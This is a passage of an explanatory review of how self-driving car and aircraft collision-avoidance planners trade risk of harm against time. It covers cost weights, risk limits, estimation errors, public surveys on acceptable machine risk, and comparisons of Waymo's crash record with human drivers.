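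Removing the penalty for closing in on the car ahead caused almost as many extra collisions and saved three times as much time. Halving the speed limit added 37 seconds per kilometre and prevented almost no collisions. A designer trying to make a car safer could therefore make its trips much longer by changing the wrong setting.

The researchers tested five planners among simulated cars with aggressive, normal and cautious driving styles. All five caused more collisions when the other cars were cautious than when they were aggressive. For one well-known rule-based planner, the collision rate in difficult scenarios rose from 3.4% to 6.9%. Cautious cars drive slowly and stop often, which probably gives a planner more chances to run into them.

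Sisask and colleagues found that two simulated cars were more likely to collide if even one of them gave little weight to avoiding collisions. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference. Raising a penalty can also stop having any effect beyond a certain point. Their cars hit the edge of the road equally often at all weights above 0.25.

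Better software can improve both safety and speed. In the difficult scenarios with simple reactive traffic, the rule-based planner caused collisions in 1.7% of cases but reached its goal in only 25%. A planner trained by reinforcement learning caused collisions in 4% and reached its goal in 80%. A combined planner, which uses the trained planner only when the rule-based one produces no acceptable plan, caused collisions in 0.8% and reached its goal in 77%. However, the combined planner's good results depend partly on other drivers getting out of its way. Among recorded traffic that couldn't react to it, it caused collisions in 11.5% of cases, compared with 3.1% for the rule-based planner alone.

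*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also varies one trained planner's behaviour, from cautious driving to driving that favours traffic flow, by changing settings while it runs. Designers can now change a car's caution in seconds, so it is more important to work out how each setting affects the people nearby.

### Planners that put a number on risk

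Some planners calculate the risk of each option directly. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), the Google patent whose penalties Goodall reproduces, describes a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic signal. It assigns a value of 100 to knowing the signal's state. The car has a 60% chance of reading the signal correctly from where it is and a 90% chance from the left lane, so moving is worth 30. The penalties for moving add up to 8, which leaves a score of 22. The threshold is 10, so the car moves. If the car plans to turn right, the penalties rise to 58 and it stays where it is.

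The other penalties in the example come to 7, which implies that the car would still move if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were as high as 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. Teller and Lombrozo also describe a second use for the same information, which would raise the value of moving to 45. The car would then move at a chance as high as 0.028%, although the pedestrian gains nothing from the second use.

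The patent doesn't show that any car used these numbers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, later obtained a patent with the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022).

Goodall sees transparency as a major advantage of this approach. After a crash, investigators could look up the magnitudes and probabilities, trace the decision, and have the numbers changed. Weighing risks also produces a recommendation in every case. Under a strict ranking of things to avoid, a car might speed up to get a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would lead to a much milder crash.

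Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that also considers who bears the risk. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass and the angle and area of impact. The scale is based on the chance of serious injury, so the results aren't probabilities of death. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest total of

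risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost

The risk cost combines four considerations:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between them
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability
- a reduction for risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It rejects any path above this limit, such as one that passes too close to a cyclist, when it has a valid alternative. If it has none, it ignores comfort and speed and minimises the risk cost. Geisslinger and colleagues don't choose a value for the limit, which they think society should agree on.

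The ethical planner, with its weights set equal, ran in 2,000 simulated scenarios, as did a selfish planner that protected only its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard one, judging by the 100 highest risks in each group. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less than they did with the selfish planner.

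The few simulated crashes were mostly consistent with this, although total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The other road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the reduction for responsibility.

The first two parts of the formula are averages over the road users the car detects, so they shrink when more people are around. If only one cyclist is in danger and the car detects ten road users instead of two, both parts fall to a fifth of their value. Based on those parts alone, the car would accept five times the risk to the cyclist to save the same amount of time. The third part ignores probability, so a 1 in a billion chance of a terrible injury counts as much as a 1 in 10 chance. At the tiny probabilities of ordinary driving, this part could easily outweigh the rest of the risk cost.

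### Limits on the total chance of failure

Another kind of planner caps the chance that anything goes wrong during a whole plan. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares a few paths under several risk measures, including expected cost, the worst case and CVaR, and finds that no path is best under all of them. One combination of measure and threshold is equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision to 0.001. If a car made a hundred manoeuvres a day, each at that limit, it would crash about once every ten days.

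Planners usually divide a plan into short steps and need a limit on the chance of failure in each. The standard method relies on Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If the limits for the steps add up to the limit for the whole plan, the plan stays within that limit.

Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a total risk limit of one in a million. Dividing the limit equally allows each step a risk of 1 in 100 million. In 99 of the steps the road is open, and the risk is one in a billion per step. In the remaining step the car passes a cyclist without slowing down, which carries a 5 in 10 million chance of hitting her. The equal division forbids this step, although the whole plan's risk of about 6 in 10 million would be within the limit.

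Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published a solution in 2008 called iterative risk allocation. The planner first gives each step an equal share of the allowed risk and finds the best plan. It then moves unused risk to the steps where the risk limit constrains the plan, and repeats this until the plan stops improving. In the example, the car can now pass the cyclist at full speed. This is efficient, but the cyclist bears more than 80% of the plan's risk.

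Adding up the risks from each step can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose passing the cyclist takes three seconds, and the planner checks the risk ten times a second and estimates it at one in a million each time. The sum is 30 in a million. But if the danger is that the sensors have misjudged her position, all 30 estimates reflect the same possible mistake, and the true risk may be close to one in a million. Checking a hundred times a second would raise the sum to 300 in a million, though the true risk would be the same.

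Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest risk at any moment instead of adding up the risks at all moments. This figure is correct if a single mistake accounts for the risk at every moment, but too low if the risks at different moments are independent.

Limiting the risk of each plan doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip, because cars constantly make new plans. If a car may accept a risk of one in a million every five seconds, it could accept a total risk of 720 in a million in an hour.

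### Near misses and needless alerts

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, assigns penalties to dangerous events instead of limiting their probability. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

Its designers assign a high penalty to a near miss, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign much lower penalties to alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest. For each combination of height difference, climb rates and time remaining, it finds the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. The aircraft carries the results as a table.

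The calculation has to penalize alerts because needless ones disrupt air traffic and may lead pilots to ignore the system. It also accounts for the value of waiting, since a few more seconds of tracking often show that two aircraft will pass safely.

In this example with invented numbers, two aircraft have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on course for a near miss. An alert now would fail to prevent it 1% of the time, and an alert five seconds later would fail 5% of the time, but by then new readings will have ruled out a near miss in 95% of cases. An alert carries a penalty of 1.

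| | Alert now | Wait five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alert | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of a near miss | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Expected cost if a near miss costs 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Expected cost if a near miss costs 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.05 |

With the lower penalty for a near miss, the system waits. Waiting prevents 19 alerts out of 20 but makes a near miss five times as likely. The system alerts at once with the higher penalty. It switches from waiting to alerting when the penalty for a near miss is about 24,000 times the penalty for an alert.

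Engineers also tune these costs by trial and error. They run the system through large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar records, count the near misses and alerts, adjust the costs, and try again. This is easier to defend than the trial and error Knox and colleagues found, because the engineers judge each version by its rates of near misses and alerts, which they can compare with those of TCAS.

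### Errors in the probabilities

If a car's software estimates every probability of death at a tenth of its true value, the car accepts ten times the intended risk. At the red light, this has the same effect as dividing the death cost by ten. If the software has a risk limit, the car can take up to ten times the risk the limit allows.

When every option is dangerous, errors in the options' relative risks matter most. In Thoma's lane-change case, staying in lane causes 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes causes 0.002. Doubling both estimates does not change the choice. But if the software underestimates by more than a third only the danger that staying in lane poses to the person at the roadside, a risk-neutral car wrongly stays in its lane.

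Rare but large errors can be worse than small, frequent ones. Suppose the car at the red light estimates a 2 in 100 million chance of a death, which is below its accepted probability of 2.7 in 100 million. But in 1 of every 10,000 such estimates, the sensors have completely missed someone, and the true chance is 1 in 10. The average chance of a death is then about 1 in 100,000, or 370 times what the car is meant to accept.

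Raising the death cost could stop the car from going, but the car would then have to wait every time it made this estimate, because it can't distinguish wrong estimates from correct ones. Including the chance of a sensor failure in the estimate would be better. With these figures, going would be acceptable only if the sensors failed this badly less than about once in 14 million estimates.

Planners also tend to choose options whose risk they have underestimated. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally useful paths that each carry a one in a million risk, and its estimate is ten times too low for five of them. It always picks one of those five because they look safest. Engineers who tested its estimates on random paths would find about 95% of them correct and might conclude that the software was reliable. Dividing a total risk limit among steps has a similar weakness, because steps with underestimated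 risks seem to save the most time for the risk they add.

In the Google patent, the car's decision depends on a 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian. If the true figure were 0.02%, the penalty for that risk would be 20 instead of 1, and the car should stay behind the truck. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, the collision probabilities cover only uncertainty about where other road users will go, not the chance that the sensors have missed someone. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in their risk model automatically affects the planner's ethical decisions.

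ACAS X handles ordinary sensor noise by averaging the penalties over the other aircraft's possible positions. But if its designers overestimate the accuracy of the sensors, the system may alert too late.

Simulations can hide these errors. Sisask and colleagues assume that their cars observe the world perfectly, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* lets its planners see every nearby vehicle, so their collision rates leave out crashes with people a real sensor would miss. Sisask and colleagues say they will have to train with hidden objects and detection errors before the software can work in practice.

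The smallest probabilities are very hard to check directly. To show with 95% confidence that going through a red light causes a death no more than 2.7 times in 100 million, a company would need about 110 million such decisions without a death. It could find out much sooner how often its sensors miss a cyclist, and use that rate to correct the estimates.

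## Surveys and experiments on the risk people accept from machines

Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to agree on the risk limit in their planner, and other researchers have tried to find out what the public would choose. Most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. When a car has to choose between two dangers, most want it to consider how many people each could kill as well as how likely a crash is.

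### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. Insurance Journal (2018) describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach rather than a cross-section of the city. Half judged the risks of human-driven cars and half those of self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

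The researchers inferred the safety factor from how respondents rated different death rates. They calculated the share of people who gave each rate one of the top two ratings, and fitted a curve showing how this share falls as the rate rises. They then compared the death rates that the same share of people would accept from human drivers and from self-driving cars. Half of the respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, which is about four times stricter. Over a range of acceptance levels, the ratio averaged 4.7.

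In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got an average ratio of 5.5. People were also stricter with machines about accidents that only damage property, with a ratio of 3.5 in both countries.

These ratios are imprecise because a small change in measured acceptance can change them a lot. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 percentage points each time the death rate rises tenfold. If acceptance is 10 points lower for self-driving cars at every death rate, the method gives a ratio of 4.6. A gap of 5 points would give 2.2, and a gap of 15 points would give 10. In groups of 250 people, chance can easily move the gap by 5 points. The similar results from two countries make a fluke less likely, but an engineer shouldn't treat "four to five" as a precise target.

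The respondents also found the risk of ordinary traffic unacceptable. China had an estimated 188 road deaths per million people a year, about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents accepted from human drivers. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* divides the world's current rate of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 by the factor of four to five, which gives a limit of about three to five deaths per 100,000. This limit is at least 60 times the 0.05 per 100,000 that half of the Chinese respondents accepted from self-driving cars.

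Designers who want to follow the survey have to choose between the two readings. In the earlier example, the million cars that each go through one red light a day kill about one resident per million a year. That is 2% to 3% of the allowance under the first reading and twice the allowance under the second.

### Distrust of the machine

Liu, Wang and Vincent also tested the factor of five more directly. They told Korean students that a taxi had the average safety of all human drivers, and asked them to rate how acceptable the risks of a trip were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 4.6 for a taxi with a human driver and 4.0 for a self-driving one. Another 120 students read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as human drivers, and their average was also 4.6. This fits the survey, but Liu and colleagues didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might also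 have closed such a small gap.

In the statistical analysis, lower trust in the self-driving taxi explained why people were less accepting of its risks, while fear and dread did not. Fear did help explain why people were less willing to ride in it.

The role of trust suggests that people may not believe the safety figures they read. If so, they demand five times the safety partly to allow for exaggeration, and good evidence from the road would lead them to demand less. If they instead object to machines killing anyone, better evidence wouldn't change their minds, and designers who wanted to respect that objection would have to give extra weight to deaths caused by machines.

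### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel marked the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, on a slider from 0 (the average driver's accident rate) to 100 (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

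The same people estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66%. This could be partly true, because a few terrible drivers may cause a large share of accidents and leave most people safer than the average. But the second study asked 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, even though only half of drivers can be in the top half.

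People who rated their own driving highly also demanded more from self-driving cars, so Shariff and colleagues thought that correcting people's view of themselves might lower their demands. In the third study, half of 1,925 online workers read that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. This half placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less of human drivers than the other half did, but about as much of self-driving cars.

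This result counts against vanity as the main cause of the high demands. The correlation in the first two studies could arise partly because some people give high answers to every question. The experiment also suggests that correcting people's belief that they are above-average drivers would have little effect, although Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames that belief for slowing the adoption of safer cars.

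Shariff and colleagues propose algorithm aversion as the other cause, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. In the third study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%.

All three studies asked people about riding in the car, but people outside it may feel differently. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites earlier research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. It also notes that researchers usually ask people how risky they find the machines, and much less often about the human drivers around them.

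### How the question changes the answer

The wording of the second study could easily confuse people. Respondents had to say how much safer than the average human a self-driving car would have to be, and they read that a car that was 50% safer would cut the lifetime chance of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200. But they answered with the percentage of drivers the car had to beat, and a car that beats 50% of drivers is only as safe as the median driver.

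A slider also makes very different demands look similar. A small movement of the handle, from 90% to 99% fewer accidents, cuts the permitted accident rate to a tenth.

The table converts several standards into the same units, using the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and assuming that deaths fall in proportion to accidents. One standard, described by Conner (2026) in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, comes from the campaign group Families for Safe Streets, which wants self-driving cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average and never worse in any set of conditions they are approved for. The last column gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it met the standard.

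| Standard | Reduction in deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer than the average driver | 10% | 0.99 | 300 million |
| As safe as the median American claims to be | 66% | 0.37 | 800 million |
| Four to five times as safe | 75–80% | 0.22–0.28 | 1.1–1.4 billion |
| Ten times as safe | 90% | 0.11 | 2.7 billion |
| A hundred times as safe | 99% | 0.011 | 27 billion |

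Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. In China they expressed the risks both per person and per kilometre, and got similar ratios. But people who don't know what one in a million means can still accept the lower risks on a list and reject the rest. The listed death rates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, with a midpoint, counting in factors of ten, of 1 in 100,000. Half of the Korean respondents accepted exactly that rate from human drivers. This may be a coincidence, and the Chinese figure was lower. The ratio between the two kinds of car is more trustworthy than either absolute figure, since both groups saw the same list.

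### Staying in lane or swerving

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 1,638 people in total, on what a car should do when both of its options are dangerous. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown.

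In Meder and colleagues' study, nobody wanted the car to swerve when staying in lane carried a 20% risk and swerving a 50% risk. When both risks were 50%, people found staying more acceptable, and about 70% preferred it when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see braking in lane as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise the expected loss.

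In the second experiment, people judged the car after learning what had happened. A collision didn't change their opinion of staying in lane. But about 40% favoured swerving when the swerve had hit nobody, and fewer than 20% did when it had hit someone. A manufacturer that fears public anger therefore has a reason to keep its cars in lane even when swerving is safer. In Thoma's lane-change case, staying in lane would mean 300 expected deaths instead of 200 over 100,000 choices.

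These experiments can't show whether people are averse to accidents with several deaths, because each option endangers only one person. People may also have wanted to protect the bystander because someone on the pavement hasn't entered the traffic.

### Five road workers or one

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, varied the chance of an accident in scenarios with different numbers of people on each side. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) describes the three studies, which had 1,011 American participants. In one study, an empty self-driving car reaches a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of an accident is 1% if the car steers towards the single worker, and 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% if it steers towards the group.

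When the risk to the single worker and the risk to the group were both 1%, 90% of people wanted the car to endanger the single worker. This share fell gradually as the risk to the group fell. The answers were almost the same as in a version with a runaway trolley, where the single person would certainly die. In that version, 49% still chose to sacrifice that person when the group had only a 20% chance of being killed.

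If an accident on either side kills everyone there, the expected deaths are equal when the risk to the group of five is a fifth of the risk to the single person. Risk-neutral people are then indifferent, so a risk-neutral public would split evenly. We would also see an even split if half the public always protected the larger group and the other half always chose the less likely accident. Adding a case with a 0.1% risk to the group would help to separate these explanations, because risk-neutral people would then steer towards the group.

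The gradual fall is more informative. At 0.5%, steering towards the group causes two and a half times as many expected deaths, yet some people had already switched to it. Unless they made mistakes, these people showed the opposite of an aversion to catastrophes. People may have given similar answers at very different levels of danger because they apply one principle throughout, or because they compare the two numbers and ignore how small both are.

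### Sharing risk between passengers and others

In a later study, Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and let them slide the car to either side. The middle position gave the lowest total chance of a collision, but on average people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants. They did so even when asked to imagine sitting in the self-driving car.

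Suppose, using invented numbers, that the self-driving car in the middle has a 2 in a billion chance of hitting a car with one occupant and the same chance of hitting a car with five. Moving towards the car with one occupant changes these chances to 4 and 1 in a billion. If everyone in the other car dies in a collision, expected deaths among people in the other cars fall from 12 to 9 per billion. But the total chance of a collision rises from 4 to 5 in a billion, which increases the risk to the self-driving car's own passenger.

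In online surveys published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred to buy cars that would always protect them. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report that this conflict disappears in everyday traffic situations. They tested almost 11,000 people in eight countries, and the vast majority in each country weighed both the severity of an accident and its probability.

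Being generous is easy when the sacrifice is this small, though. The passenger in the example accepts an added 1 in a billion chance of death, a risk valued at about a cent using the federal value of a statistical life. Agreeing to certain death is very different, so the two sets of results don't really contradict each other.

The agreement between countries also doesn't settle how risk averse the car should be. Someone who is risk neutral about deaths would move the car away from the fuller vehicle, and so would someone strongly averse to large accidents. The German participants knew only that the risks were very small and grew as the distance shrank, so their answers don't show how much extra risk to one person they would accept to protect five.

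None of these experiments resembles the choice at the red light, where the car endangers someone only to save time. Researchers could avoid the problem of tiny probabilities by asking about a whole fleet. For example, they could ask whether a million cars should each go through one empty-looking red light a day if this would save six million hours a year and kill ten people.

### Whether to follow the public

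Krügel argues that because citizens use the roads, they should have a say in how machines distribute risk. Critics reply that nobody should base life-and-death decisions on gut feelings about invented scenarios. They also point out that surveys collect preferences without the arguments behind them, that some preferences may be racist, and that most respondents have little experience of self-driving cars. These are good reasons not to copy an average answer into software, but weaker reasons to ignore the public altogether, because the manufacturer would then choose the level of risk for people who never agreed to it.

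The main argument against waiting until self-driving cars satisfy the public is that people will die in the meantime. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) describe a model of how the cars' safety changes over time. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they used it to compare 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers saves more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. This holds in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term.

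The initial 10% contributes very little to this. If the 11% of Americans who would accept such a car did an average share of the driving and all switched to it, about 400 fewer people would die each year. If cars that were 90% safer did half of all driving, about 16,500 fewer people would die each year. The case for early release therefore depends on it bringing that later stage closer by giving carmakers more driving data to learn from. If companies could improve the cars as quickly with simulators and small test fleets, waiting would cause far fewer deaths. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for trying out other assumptions, describes the forces behind such projections as "deeply uncertain".

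The same figures support the argument from trust. If an early release led to crashes that delayed wide adoption by a year, the delay would cancel about forty years of the initial savings. Liu and colleagues warn of such a backlash, because people judge crashes more harshly when a self-driving car is involved. Shariff and colleagues cite some evidence that bad crashes frighten people. In polls, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. But this fear may pass quickly, and they also mention anecdotes of nervous passengers relaxing once they were in the car.

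Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise a different problem with the 10% rule. Its comparison with human drivers can be misleading. New self-driving cars usually have automatic emergency braking, and many older cars don't. A fleet could have 10% fewer deaths than average only because of its brakes, while its software drove worse than a person would in the same car. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a car that drove only on the safest roads could also appear to meet the public's demand without being any better than a human driver.

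Koopman and Widen note that a safety margin of ten times or more would make many of these details unimportant, although it might demand more safety than necessary. They also object that early release puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. This objection is strongest if the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers. If the cars are already somewhat safer for every group of road users, today's public benefits too, and a regulator who makes everyone wait until the cars are five times safer has to justify the extra deaths during the delay.

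Liu and colleagues accept that a strict rule could lead to many deaths and keep the cars from getting the experience they need to improve. They suggest looking for a compromise and say that their thresholds aren't meant for immediate use in regulation. Regulators could allow a small number of cars onto the roads once there is good evidence that they are safer than human drivers for each group of road users, and allow more as the evidence grows. People who distrust the cars could decline to ride in them but would still have to share the road with them.

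## Records of deployed machines

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. The records are much less informative about deaths, and they can't show directly how much risk the cars' designers chose to accept.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

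| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| An injury, with one vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

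Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, but a car that brakes more readily than people expect would probably get hit from behind more often.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues,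 describes the method.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, has independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a driver would have reported, 68% fewer than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

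Results varied widely by city. The institute found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone quoting a single percentage should say what it compares.

### Objections to the comparison

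Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls Waymo's claims overstated and says it will be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect total safety at scale. He adds that even if the claims are true, they don't apply to other companies.

A common objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with no one inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen just as much as crashes with injuries. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are more convincing, because an empty car is no safer for people outside it.

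Critics also question the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk people and people in older cars. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. There is no similar figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

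Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. KOA's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) reports that a study by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found Waymo more dangerous than New York's human-driven cabs. Miller (2026) rejects that finding as wrong. Waymo says no public data on taxis would allow a comparison across a wide range of crashes. To match Waymo's injury record, New York's cab drivers would need to crash less than a fifth as often as average drivers on the same streets. Professional drivers may well be better than average, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

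The objection about changing software is harder to answer. Waymo pools the miles from every version. It had some 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and added about 51 million from April to June. If a bad update had doubled the injury crash rate in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. It was 82% at the end of both March and June, so the newer software was probably not much worse on average. But a good average over past versions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe.

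### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Suppose they had never been in a fatal crash. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

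*r* = ln 20 / *n* = 3.0 / 271.3 million = 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles

The American average for all drivers was 1.10 in 2025, so even a record with no deaths over this distance would barely rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as the average driver.

Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle struck six others at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described this as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), another car then ran over the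 motorcyclist and drove away.

A third death came after the period Waymo's figures cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. According to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026), the Waymo was empty and had slowed down before the impact.

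The reports don't blame the Waymo for any of these deaths. Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that having no fatal crashes is quite different from having no at-fault fatal crashes. A comparison with the national average has to include all fatal crashes, because that average also includes crashes in which one driver did nothing wrong. But a crash that happened while the car was stopped at a red light is almost no evidence of the risks its software takes.

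Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, a third below the 2025 national average. But with so few deaths, the 95% upper bound is 2.3, about twice the average. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over both cars' mileage, whereas a death in a collision with a Waymo counts entirely against Waymo's mileage.

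Waymo would need about 1.1 billion miles in total, with no deaths after the first two, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is at most half the 2025 average. Including the Dallas death raises this to 1.4 billion. Koopman similarly estimated, in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, that Waymo needs about a billion more miles of data to support its safety claims.

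These calculations assume that the software and the roads stay the same. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, notes that aerospace researchers studied the same problem almost 25 years before RAND did so for cars. Another engineer in the discussion accepts that the assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If a company has too little evidence for its claim even assuming nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

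Simulation can partly make up for the shortage of miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that people make, but crashes caused by people can't include the mistakes that only software would make.

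### Chosen risks and mistakes

A crash rate combines deaths from risks the machine accepted with deaths from errors it did not foresee, so the rate alone doesn't show how much a higher death cost would reduce deaths. Suppose two fleets each cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The first accepts a risk of 0.4 to save time, and sensor failures cause the other 0.1. The second accepts a risk of 0.05, and failures cause the other 0.45. If both companies raised the death cost enough to halve the accepted risk, the first fleet's death rate would fall to 0.3 and the second's to 0.475.

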